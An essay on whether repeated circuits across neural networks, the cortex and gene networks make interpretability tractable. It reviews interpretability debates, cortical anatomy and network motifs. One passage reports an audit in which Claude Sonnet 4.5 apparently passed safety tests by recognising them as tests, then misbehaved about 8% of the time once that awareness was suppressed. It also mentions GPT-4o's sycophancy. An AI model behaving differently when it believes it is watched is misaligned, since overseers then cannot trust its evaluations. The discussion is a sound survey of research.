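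Knowing the training recipe may also not reveal what people most want to know, which is how a particular model works. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small language models repeatedly with different random seeds and found that attention heads in the middle layers varied a good deal from run to run. Adding weight decay, which discourages large weights, made the heads more alike. A recipe can therefore narrow the range of mechanisms without determining which of them a given model has. Anyone deciding whether that model is safe needs to examine the model as well as the code. The variation also means that an explanation of those heads in one model may not apply to another.

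Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and a good catalogue of motifs would be a start on one. They also suggest looking for a proof that no such description exists, but they don't claim to have proved that understanding a trained network is impossible.

### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, want researchers to begin studying trained networks with patterns of activity across many neurons, rather than with individual neurons or circuits. They regard large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections produce behaviour that the parts don't have individually. Meteorologists take a similar approach to the weather, which they forecast without following every molecule.

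Critics also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably build something far smaller that did the same. This argument works against the hope of a paragraph-length explanation, but it is weaker against a long catalogue of circuits that researchers consult one entry at a time.

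A harder objection to answer is that relying on recurring circuits can hide edge cases. Much of a model's complexity deals with situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the situations where a failure does harm. People who have learned a general pattern tend to overlook its exceptions, so a researcher who treats a hundred similar circuits as copies of one may miss important differences between them.

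Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the field's returns to be "roughly nonexistent". In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning when tested on one set of sentences, but responded to quite different kinds of sentences in another set. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed a single task. The components they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

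Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering as an alternative to studying circuits. Researchers find a direction in a model's activations that is associated with some property, such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behaviour. In support, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the finding that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which they think suggests that individual components explain little. But a network might also keep working without a layer because other layers do nearly the same thing, which would be a form of recurrence.

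Representation engineering assumes that properties such as honesty correspond to directions in a model's activations, so it depends on much of Olah's first claim, about features, but not on his claims about circuits. It can also miss edge cases, because a single direction is a very short description of how a model handles honesty.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to this sort of scepticism by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up. He also lists cases where studying the insides of models led to better ones, including state space models that researchers improved after discovering induction heads. But he concedes that he has no success story on safety. People noticed the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o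 from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no one identified a circuit behind the sycophancy.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind devoted much of its work in 2024 to sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. It would now work on safety problems in current models, measure its progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest methods first. Its reasons included superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, where other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one, so that the ablation misleads researchers about what the part did.

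The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it was good at recognising them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The top-down approach succeeded here without using circuits.

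Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on the post. Nanda's team doesn't go that far. It describes ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He doesn't expect anything else to guarantee it either, and he opposes a massive cut in the field's funding.

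Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger goal in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that a method people understand is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to fail with some warning. He also thinks progress has been good. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. At 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out the MLP blocks. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

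His group got those circuits by training new models with very few connections, and he can only guess that the method will extend to existing models. Even in the new models, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits he describes. He presents recurrence only as a hope, writing that researchers who understand small models rigorously "might find recurring motifs" and could then use them to make their methods more efficient.

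One commenter on Gao's essay objects that the world is very detailed and AI systems inherit much of that detail, more than any human can hold in mind. Looking things up as needed doesn't fully solve this, because a perfect answer to one question also requires an argument that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar point about balloons. Motifs could shorten the argument, but only if someone could show that nothing else in the network mattered.

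### Six questions in dispute

1. Is the cortex uniform? Byrnes thinks its areas differ in their settings, and Marcus and colleagues thought they might differ in kind. In 2016 Marblestone noted that nobody had detailed wiring maps of several areas with which to check.

2. Does wiring fix function? Marcus and colleagues mention a proposed neural circuit that picks out the largest of its inputs at some settings and computes something else at others. If such circuits are common, recognising a motif won't reveal what it does.

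3. Do separately trained networks learn the same features? A shared dictionary of features requires it. Representation engineering depends on it less, because researchers can look for a direction afresh in each model.

4. Do the same circuits form in separately trained networks? Two networks could share their features and still connect them differently. Explaining the training would then say little about how either one works, and a circuit found in one might not exist in the other.

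5. Does a network reuse its parts for different tasks? Reuse would leave researchers with fewer parts to study, but each part would be harder to describe, and an account based on one task could miss what it does in another.

6. Does recurrence save enough work? Someone could answer yes to the other five questions and still side with the critics on this one, if most of a large model consists of facts and exceptions that occur only once.

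## Whether the cortex is built from one repeated circuit

Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that every part of the cortex contains much the same local circuit, and that areas do different things mainly because they connect to different parts of the body and brain. Steven Byrnes and Gary Marcus disagree about this idea. Anatomists also still disagree about it after almost fifty years, partly because they measure different things.

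### Mountcastle's argument

In 1957 Mountcastle published recordings from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and the position of the body. When he lowered an electrode straight down from the surface, almost every neuron along its path responded to the same kind of stimulus at the same spot, such as pressure on one patch of skin or the bending of one joint. When he inserted the electrode at a slant, the kind of stimulus changed abruptly along its path. He concluded that the neurons form vertical columns. Plebe (2018), in *The search of "canonical" explanations for the cerebral cortex*, gives their width as no more than half a millimetre.

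Mountcastle turned this into a general theory in a 1978 essay. He considered the smallest unit of the cortex to be the minicolumn, a vertical thread of about 110 neurons, and supposed that many minicolumns together make up a column of the kind he had recorded from. The cortex seemed to have the same cell types in the same layers in every area examined, but areas plainly differed in where their signals came from and where they went. So he argued that the visual cortex is visual because it gets its input from the eyes, and that the motor cortex is motor only because of its connections. If he was right, anyone who worked out the local circuit in one area would understand a good deal about all the others.

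That is close to the saving Olah hoped to get from motifs. It depends on the local wiring being alike across the cortex and on the same wiring doing the same job. Anatomy can test only the first condition, so the second needs other methods, such as rerouting an animal's visual input to its auditory cortex. Even similarity of wiring is hard to test because, as Plebe points out, people who call the cortex uniform are making a quantitative claim without saying how to measure it. Cortical areas look very alike compared with the varied clusters of cells in the brainstem, but a trained anatomist can still tell many cortical areas apart under a microscope.

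### A circuit from the visual cortex of cats

In 1989, Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed a wiring diagram, something Mountcastle hadn't done, and called it the canonical microcircuit. They recorded from inside single neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats while briefly stimulating the fibres from the thalamus with electricity. A typical neuron was briefly excited and then inhibited for much longer, and the inhibition took hold faster in the deep layers than near the surface. A model with only three groups of neurons, one inhibitory and two excitatory, reproduced these responses.

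Later versions of the diagram have more parts. In the one that *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* describes, a signal takes roughly this route:

1. Fibres from the thalamus excite both excitatory and inhibitory neurons in layer 4. This input is weak.
2. The excitatory neurons excite one another, which amplifies the signal.
3. The inhibitory neurons damp the excitatory ones and keep the amplification from running away.
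4. Layer 4 passes the signal up to layers 2 and 3.
5. Layers 2 and 3 exchange signals with layer 5.
6. Layer 5 sends output to layer 6 and to structures below the cortex.

The amplification is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the thalamus supplies an input $x$, and the local neurons feed back a fraction $g$ of whatever excitation they have. The total is

$$x + gx + g^2x + \dots = \frac{x}{1-g}$$

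With $g = 0.8$, the circuit multiplies its input by 5. If inhibition lowers $g$ to 0.6, the circuit multiplies its input by only 2.5. A modest change in connection strength therefore halves the response without changing the wiring diagram.

Douglas and his colleagues had evidence from one area of one species. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, the diagram's proponents assume that the same wiring repeats across areas and species. Most of the anatomical work since then bears on whether that assumption is justified.

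### Counting neurons

Mountcastle's figure of 110 neurons came from a group at Oxford, who published their full results two years after his essay. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The basic uniformity in structure of the neocortex*, cut slices of brain 25 micrometres thick. In each slice they marked off a strip 30 micrometres wide, running from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter, and counted every neuron in it. They did this for six areas in five species. These are the average counts for four of the areas:

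| | Motor | Touch | Frontal | Primary visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109 | 112 | 111 | 112 |
| Rat | 108 | 107 | 104 | 108 |
| Cat | 104 | 107 | 108 | 110 |
| Macaque | 110 | 109 | 112 | 268 |
| Human | 102 | 104 | 103 | 259 |

Outside the primary visual cortex of primates, every average neuron count in the study is between 102 and 115. This is surprising because the cortex is much thicker in some of these places than in others. Neurons are further apart in larger brains, by about the amount needed to keep the count constant.

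Ordinary laboratory errors could change these counts substantially. Rockel and colleagues first got a low count for the human visual cortex, and got 259 only after they restained the slices more deeply. In one macaque's visual cortex they counted about 170 neurons per strip, compared with about 270 in the others, until they realised that someone had cut its slices 15 micrometres thick instead of 25. Both corrections seem right, and the restained slices still gave about 110 for the neighbouring area.

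By contrast, Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied threefold across nine primate species and a tree shrew. They dissolved brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in samples of it, and divided the total by the surface area of the cortex. Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, then repeated the Oxford counts with modern stereology, a set of sampling rules that correct for problems such as cells sliced in half at the edge of a section. They confirmed the original finding for the same areas and species, though with totals about 14% lower, by Plebe's account.

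*The elephant brain in numbers* reports 122,998 neurons per square millimetre for the squirrel monkey, 80,064 for humans and 10,752 for the elephant. It describes Carlo and Stevens's sample as too limited to show that the number is constant across mammals.

Tissue shrinkage and the primary visual cortex explain some of this disagreement. A count of 110 per strip works out at about 147,000 neurons per square millimetre, the figure Herculano-Houzel and colleagues quote, which is well above 80,064. But Rockel and colleagues also found that a human brain shrank by 18% in each direction as they prepared it, and correcting their human counts for this gives roughly 93,000 outside the visual cortex. The primary visual cortex has some 2.5 times as many neurons per strip as other areas. If it covered a fifth of the cortex in a small monkey and 3% in a human, it would raise the monkey's average by 30%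 and the human's by less than 5%. Neither factor accounts for the elephant, whose figure is about an eighth of the human one, so a constant count across all mammals looks wrong.

The evidence that neurons per unit of cortical surface are constant is less clear within one brain. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports that an area's surface accounts for only about 54% of the variation in its number of neurons, a much looser relationship than the table above suggests. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* also cites evidence that neurons per unit of surface vary within individual brains.

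The decades-long dispute over neuron counts has limited bearing on the hypothesis, because counts don't determine wiring. Even 110 neurons have 11,990 possible one-way connections among them, so two strips with identical counts could have entirely different circuits. An area could also follow the standard wiring plan with twice the usual number of every type of cell.

### Columns without a standard size

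Columns are weaker evidence for a repeated circuit than cell counts are. Plebe reports that in the primary visual cortex, bands of neurons that favour one eye over the other are about 500 micrometres wide, whereas columns for the orientation of edges are about 100. The same patch of cortex therefore belongs to columns of different sizes for different properties, and the two kinds of column can't both be the basic unit.

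Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued against columns in a 2005 review, *The cortical column*. They concentrated on the most studied columns, the bands of visual cortex that respond mainly to one eye or the other. Some species lack these bands, and nobody has found a visual ability unique to animals that have them. Some squirrel monkeys have clear bands while others have hardly any, and the pattern can differ between parts of one monkey's visual cortex. Horton and Adams concluded that these columns may have no function, and that the column had failed as a unifying principle. They thought researchers would have to describe the circuits of each area separately.

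Their evidence weakens the case for the column more than the case for a repeated circuit. The bands reflect how fibres for the two eyes separate across the cortical sheet, and two monkeys could differ in this while their layers connected in the same order. The canonical microcircuit doesn't depend on columns either. Its diagram specifies which populations of neurons connect to which, but not where one copy ends and the next begins, which *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* counts as one of its advantages. However, without those boundaries nobody can point to a single copy of the circuit or count how many there are, so "repeated" has to mean that the same rules of connection hold everywhere.

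The thread-like minicolumns are also a problematic candidate for a repeated circuit, because their neurons differ between cortical areas. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reviews work on pyramidal cells, the most common kind of excitatory neuron, in layer 3 of macaques and marmosets. In the primary visual cortex, the branches that collect each cell's input cover a small area, fork little and carry few spines, the small bumps where most excitatory connections form. The area covered, the amount of forking and the number of spines all increase in the next visual area and keep increasing further forward. A neuron near the front of the brain therefore probably combines many more signals than one in the same layer at the back, although a wiring diagram would show both as the same box.

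### Areas without a visible layer 4

The canonical route starts in layer 4, which some areas seem to lack. Anatomists call these areas agranular, because small, tightly packed cells give layer 4 a grainy look. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that the standard diagram comes from the primary visual cortex, which is perhaps the most extreme type of cortex, with very dense cells and very distinct layers. Most of the cortex lies on a gradient between that and sparse areas with blurred layers. They doubt that connections stay the same when the layers they link vary so much, and they argue for a separate circuit for agranular areas.

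A month earlier, a group that included Kenneth Harris and Gordon Shepherd had reported that the motor cortex of mice has a layer 4 after all. In *A genuine layer 4 in motor cortex with prototypical synaptic circuit connectivity*, Yamawaki, Borges and colleagues (2014) looked for neurons with the connections of layer 4 rather than for a visible band of small cells. They found them in a thin zone at the border of layers 3 and 5. As in layer 4 of sensory areas, these neurons receive excitation from the thalamus, pass it on to layers 2 and 3 with little coming back, and have only weak links to distant parts of the cortex.

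An area that looks different turned out to have familiar wiring, so the look of the tissue can mislead in the opposite direction to the one Marcus and his colleagues worried about. But this finding covers only one area in one species. For the agranular frontal cortex of macaques, *Agranular frontal cortical microcircuit underlying cognitive control in macaques* offers what it calls a first draft of the circuit, which depends on many untested assumptions. Most of the available data came from neighbouring areas that do have a layer 4, and covered mainly the upper layers. With little data on the deep layers, the draft assumes that the connections within them follow the same pattern as those within the upper layers. A circuit assembled this way can't be used as evidence that the frontal cortex follows the standard plan.

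### Cell types in two distant areas

Neurons that look alike can use different genes, and genes help determine which connections a neuron forms. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018) compared the primary visual cortex with a frontal area that helps to plan movements, at the opposite end of the mouse cortex. They measured which genes were active in each of 23,822 cells and grouped the cells by similar gene activity. They found 133 types, of which 61 were inhibitory neurons, 56 were excitatory neurons and 16 weren't neurons.

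All but two of the inhibitory neuron types appeared in both areas, but only five of the excitatory types did. Mountcastle's idea of a repeated circuit therefore seems right for inhibitory neurons but wrong for excitatory ones, which make up most of the cortex.

The number of types exaggerates the difference, though. Like the number of features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, it depends partly on how finely researchers divide things up. Tasic and colleagues paired each excitatory type with its closest match in the other area and found that a median of 78 genes differed in activity, compared with about 9,500 genes detected in a typical cell. For inhibitory types the median was 2. Both areas also have the same broad classes of excitatory neuron, which differ in where they send their fibres. *Cell-type specific transcriptomic signatures of neocortical circuit organization*, a reanalysis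 of the same data, finds that excitatory neurons differ more by class than by area.

The two areas were also about as far apart as two areas of the mouse cortex can be. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* reports that later work sampled the areas in between and found that the cell types blend gradually into one another. This gradient fits Byrnes's picture of one design with different settings better than it fits a set of separate circuits.

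The primary visual cortex of primates is an exception here as well. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* mapped more than 18 million cells from human fetuses. Most differences between areas were gradual from front to back, but the boundary between the primary visual cortex and its neighbour was abrupt by the twentieth week of pregnancy. In adults, Jorstad et al. (2023) compared eight areas and found layer 4 cell types that occur only in the primary visual cortex. The canonical microcircuit was originally based on the primary visual cortex of cats, which has an ordinary cell count, so some of the oddities may be unique to primates.

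Among excitatory neurons, the 78 genes could include the molecular tags that Marcus and his colleagues proposed, but it is unclear whether these genes change the local wiring. Some of the excitatory types that Tasic and colleagues found match particular long-distance destinations. For example, of the three types in the frontal area that send fibres furthest down, two project to the thalamus and one to the medulla, at the base of the brain. Mountcastle expected such differences, since he thought that areas differ in their outside connections. Inhibitory neurons mostly connect locally, so there is less reason for them to vary. This reading fits the data well, but gene activity can't confirm it without a map of the connections.

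### Tracing the wiring itself

Maps of neural connections now exist for small pieces of cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes the largest from a mouse. The consortium recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse watching videos. It then imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue with electron microscopes and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the contact points between neurons. The tissue includes parts of the primary visual cortex and three other visual areas. Software still makes mistakes when it follows a thin fibre through thousands of images, and people have checked only a subset of the neurons in detail.

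Neuroscientists already knew that neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex tend to connect to each other if they respond to similar things. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* finds the same tendency between layers and between areas, including in feedback connections from higher to lower areas. *The synaptic architecture of layer 5 thick tufted excitatory neurons* describes something very like a motif in the same data. It involves the large layer 5 cells that send output below the cortex. Their local connections are mainly to a few types of inhibitory cell, which connect back to the same kind of large cell.

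This is good evidence that one rule can hold in several areas. But the areas are neighbours that all handle vision, so some similarity is expected. This dataset can't rule out a different rule in the frontal cortex. A direct test would be to reconstruct two distant areas, ideally from one animal, and compare them cell type by cell type.

For now, the nearest substitute is to compare maps that different groups made in different places. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these maps. In one, Sievers and colleagues reconstructed a full column in the area that handles touch from a mouse's whiskers. Excitatory cells in the column strongly excite others of the same type, consistent with the mutual excitation that Douglas and his colleagues proposed. Every layer also repeats a circuit of inhibitory cells,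 some of which inhibit the others.

The diagram was roughly right about which populations excite one another, but the order of the steps holds up less well. Sievers and colleagues found strong connections from layer 4 to layer 5 that bypass layers 2 and 3. Other groups have shown that the thalamus can drive layer 5 directly, and that some layer 5 cells send strong signals back up. The six steps above are therefore one of several routes that run at the same time.

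Cortical circuits also vary between species. *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (2022) reports 2.5 times as many inhibitory neurons in human samples as in mouse samples. Yet human pyramidal cells don't receive far more inhibition relative to excitation, because the chance that a given fibre connects to a given cell also differs between the species. The circuits are therefore very different in cell counts but similar in the balance of inputs to a pyramidal cell.

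### One plan with many settings

Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, describe the cortex as a set of variations on a theme, which seems to fit the evidence best. They compare its areas to hands and feet, which have corresponding bones in the same arrangement but with different sizes and proportions that suit hands to grasping and feet to walking. Biologists call this serial homology. On this view, cortical areas share the same classes of cell and the same rules for how those classes connect. They differ mostly in amounts, such as the number of cells in a class or the strength of a connection.

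Excitatory neurons fall into three main classes: those that project only within the cortex and nearby structures, those that project far below the cortex, and those that project to the thalamus. Layer 4 neurons, a special case of the first class, excite other neurons in that class but receive little input back. Those other neurons excite the second class and also receive little input back from it. Harris and Shepherd found this order in studies of frontal, visual, touch and motor cortex. They think it matters more than the layers, since neurons of two classes can share a layer but connect differently.

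The largest reported differences are in layer 4. In mice, it has a separate barrel-shaped clump for each whisker, and in the star-nosed mole it has a map of the nose. In cats, layer 4 neurons combine signals from the thalamus to respond to edges of one orientation. In tree shrews, this selectivity arises a step later, in layers 2 and 3. Some of this variation comes from the input. Rodents with extra whiskers grow extra barrels, as one would expect from Mountcastle's argument.

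Harris and Shepherd saw little evidence of major differences in local wiring outside layer 4. But few researchers had looked, and most of the data came from the touch and motor areas of rodents. Harris and Shepherd also left open whether cortical areas share the finer subdivisions of each class. In the later gene data, 59 of 61 inhibitory types appear at both ends of the mouse cortex, but only 5 of 56 excitatory types do. The broad classes therefore recur in every area that researchers have examined closely, while most of the finest excitatory types don't.

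Granier and colleagues take the shared plan further and show how short a description of the cortex could become if it held. They suppose that a few "blueprints", tables of which cell types connect to which, cover all the connections within and between areas. Take their example of 10 areas, each with 10 cell types and 100 neurons of each type. That makes 10,000 neurons and 100 million possible connections, so listing which ones exist takes 100 million bits. Listing only how each type in each area connects to each type in every area, with four kinds of connection to choose from, takes 20,000 bits. If every pair of areas uses one of four blueprints, 1,000 bits are enough. (The preprint prints larger totals, but these are what its formulas give.)

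Most of that saving comes from describing cell types instead of single neurons, which shortens the description by a factor of 5,000. Reusing blueprints across areas shortens it by another factor of 20. With 180 areas, near the top of the range researchers count in humans, that second factor would grow to about 100. Reuse would still be very useful to an anatomist, who could learn four tables and a list of which areas use each one.

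Even so, the list wouldn't be simple. Granier and colleagues describe a measure of how neatly the areas of the mouse cortex form a hierarchy, from 0% (random) to 100% (perfect), and the mouse scores 19%. Single neurons in its visual cortex also send fibres to particular combinations of other areas, so neurons of one type in one area don't all have the same destinations. If areas differ mainly in their outside connections, as Mountcastle thought, much of what distinguishes them lies in these irregular connections.

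The 5,000-fold saving comes from leaving out which individual neurons connect. By Harris and Shepherd's figures, a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex has about 100,000 neurons, 10 billion possible connections among them, and a billion synapses. Perhaps half of those synapses are made by fibres from elsewhere, and a connected pair of neurons usually shares four or five. That leaves roughly 100 million connected pairs, or one in a hundred of those possible. The rate is 10 or 20% for some kinds of pair, such as neurons in the visual cortex that respond to the same things. Someone who knew the whole plan could give the probability that any two neurons connect, but would have to examine the tissue to find out whether they do.

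## Whether the same wiring performs the same computation

Mountcastle's theory and the plan to understand each motif only once both assume that a pattern of connections does the same job wherever it occurs. This is hard to test in the cortex, because nobody has a full wiring map of it or knows what most of its areas compute. Biologists have had more success with gene regulation. They have mapped several hundred connections between genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, and can send a cell a signal and measure which genes respond.

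### Counting patterns in gene networks

Some genes code for proteins called transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off. A map of a gene network has an arrow from each such gene to every gene it controls. Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, a group that included Uri Alon, searched these maps for small patterns of arrows that occur more often than chance would explain:

1. They counted every pattern of three connected genes (there are 13 possible patterns) and of four (199).
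2. They shuffled the arrows to make 1,000 random networks, in which each gene kept its original number of incoming and outgoing arrows.
3. They repeated the count in each random network.
4. They called a pattern a motif if a random network had less than a 1% chance of containing as many copies as the real one.

The shuffled networks had to keep each gene's number of arrows because a gene that controls dozens of others produces many patterns by itself. For four-gene patterns, they also had to match the real network's count of each three-gene pattern. Otherwise a four-gene pattern could count as a motif just because it contained a common three-gene one.

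Only one three-gene pattern qualified in *E. coli*. In this pattern, the feedforward loop, gene X controls gene Y, and both X and Y control gene Z. The real network had 40 feedforward loops, while the random ones had 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The difference, divided by the standard deviation, is called a Z-score:

$$\frac{40 - 7}{3} = 11$$

(Milo and colleagues report 10 because they didn't round first.) Yeast had 70 feedforward loops, where chance would give about 11. One four-gene pattern, the bi-fan, also qualified in both species. In a bi-fan, two genes each control the same two others.

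You can't tell what a pattern does from how often it occurs. Milo and colleagues also found more feedforward loops than expected by chance in the nervous system of a worm and in some electronic chips, and *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* (2016) found the same among the links between political blogs. It is hard to think of one function that would explain all of these. In the gene networks, most genes had no particular tendency to be in feedforward loops, and a few genes accounted for much of the excess.

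Bloem and de Rooij (2019), in *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression*, regard the significance test as only a heuristic. They instead count a pattern as a motif if describing it once and referring back to it shortens the description of the whole network. This is close to what interpretability researchers want, but it shortens only the list of connections, and a reader would still have to work out what each copy of the pattern does.

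### A filter for brief signals

Milo and colleagues suggested that a feedforward loop could ignore brief signals. Suppose that X and Y both activate Z, and that Z needs both of them, as in a logical AND gate. A signal makes protein X active at once, and X switches on production of protein Y. The amount of Y then rises towards a maximum:

$$Y(t) = Y_{\max}\,(1 - e^{-at})$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which cells lose Y, through breakdown and through dilution as they grow. Z switches on only when Y reaches some threshold $K$. Setting $Y(t) = K$ and solving for the time gives Alon's formula for the delay:

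$$T = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{1 - K/Y_{\max}}\right]$$

If cells double every 30 minutes and lose Y only by dilution, $a$ is 0.023 per minute. With a threshold at half the maximum, the delay is 30 minutes. A signal that lasts 10 minutes brings Y to only 21% of its maximum, so Z never switches on. But when a long signal ends, X becomes inactive and production of Z stops without a delay, because the AND gate needs both X and Y. This wiring keeps the cell from wasting resources on responses to random fluctuations.

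Alon's group later measured this behaviour in *E. coli*. The genes for digesting the sugar arabinose responded late when the signal appeared and promptly when it stopped, as predicted from the pattern.

The prediction also depended on the gate and the threshold, not just the three arrows. If Z needs only one of X and Y, as in an OR gate, it switches on as soon as the signal arrives and stays on after the signal ends until Y falls to the threshold, which takes 30 minutes with the same numbers. This loop responds to brief signals and ignores brief interruptions, roughly the opposite of what the loop with the AND gate did. With an AND gate and a threshold at 10% of the maximum, the delay is under 5 minutes, so the 10-minute signal gets through.

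Each of the three arrows in a feedforward loop can stand for activation or repression, so there are eight types of loop. Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026) note in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks* that some of these types are much more common than others in *E. coli* and yeast. Earlier researchers had linked two abundant types to particular functions, but had no single explanation for the frequencies of all eight.

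### One wiring diagram with several behaviours

In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) simulated five versions of the bi-fan, four of them based on bi-fans in yeast. They used about 30 equations for the amounts of each molecule. With steady inputs, one version passed its two inputs through as outputs, and another responded only when both inputs were present. The researchers concluded that the motif has no characteristic behaviour.

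Some of this variety would show in a more detailed diagram, because the versions mix activation and repression differently. But two of them have identical arrows, all of which activate. One behaves as an AND gate because both proteins must bind before the target gene responds, and the other behaves as an OR gate because either one is enough. More generally, an on-or-off gene with two inputs could follow any of 16 rules, 10 of which depend on both inputs, and the arrows alone don't determine which rule it follows.

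Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, agree that a motif's structure doesn't strongly determine which patterns of gene activity it can produce, but argue that it does determine more abstract properties, such as the complexity of its behaviour and the variety of repeating cycles it can settle into. Knowing these properties could help someone compare kinds of network, but it wouldn't tell them what a particular copy of a motif is for.

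Artificial neurons have the same ambiguity. Take two neurons that receive inputs $x$ and $y$ with the same weights and differ only in an added constant:

| $x$ | $y$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first neuron is active only when both inputs are present, and the second is active when either is.

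Ingram and colleagues explain that the missing details, such as how fast each protein binds, are difficult to measure on a large scale in biology, but anyone with access to a neural network can read every weight and constant exactly. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a family because their weights are rotated copies of one another, which is a far stricter test than having the same connections. A motif defined by its weights is a much better guide to what it computes than one defined only by its connections, although researchers still have to find out what $x$ and $y$ represent.

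### Different settings with the same rhythm

Strict tests can also miss circuits that do the same job in different ways. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied a small group of neurons that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Three kinds of cell fire in turn, in a regular rhythm. They simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-cell circuit with seven connections, combining five or six strengths for each connection with five or six versions of each cell.

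Researchers compared 15 features of each circuit's rhythm, such as its period, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 of the circuits (2.2%), every feature fell within the normal range. All 150 combinations of cells could produce a normal rhythm, and six of the seven connections could take any strength tested in circuits with normal rhythms. The seventh was almost always weak or absent. Two of these circuits had nearly identical rhythms even though the settings the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three.

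The simulations also support Ingram and colleagues' objection. Nearly 98% of the circuits failed to produce a normal rhythm, although all had the same wiring diagram with different settings. When Prinz and colleagues kept the connection strengths fixed and swapped the cells, some cells fell silent and others fired in the wrong order. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 further models with different settings and similar output. Their rhythm survived changes to the connections better than changes to the cells' own properties, which a wiring diagram leaves out.

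These results come from models, and real lobsters might use a much narrower range of settings. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined the conclusion using their own experiments and simulations. Even so, the model results show that a matching rhythm is weak evidence of matching settings. Researchers face a related problem when they find different subgraphs for one behaviour in a language model.

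### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

If a cortical area gets its function from its inputs, as Mountcastle thought, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes should start to process vision. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested this in ferrets. One day after birth, they cut off the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus and removed one of the usual targets of fibres from the eyes. These fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

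In the rewired adult ferrets, neurons in the auditory cortex responded to stripes of particular orientations, and were as selective as neurons in a normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets didn't respond to the stripes. The rewired cortex also had a map of orientations. As in the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons mostly preferred similar orientations, and in some places the preferences were arranged around a point like the blades of a pinwheel.

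The map was less orderly than a normal one. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex, and its patches of similar neurons were larger and less regular. These differences might come from the cortex or from the signal, because the rewired areas got most of their input from a different class of cells in the eye.

In a later experiment, other rewired ferrets learned to make one response to light and another to sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, they made the response they had learned for light. They lost most of this ability when the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, object that an animal can detect a light without detecting orientation, so the ferrets may not have used their new map. The ferrets could also distinguish coarser stripes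 from finer ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. That requires more than detecting a light, but it doesn't test whether they could distinguish orientations.

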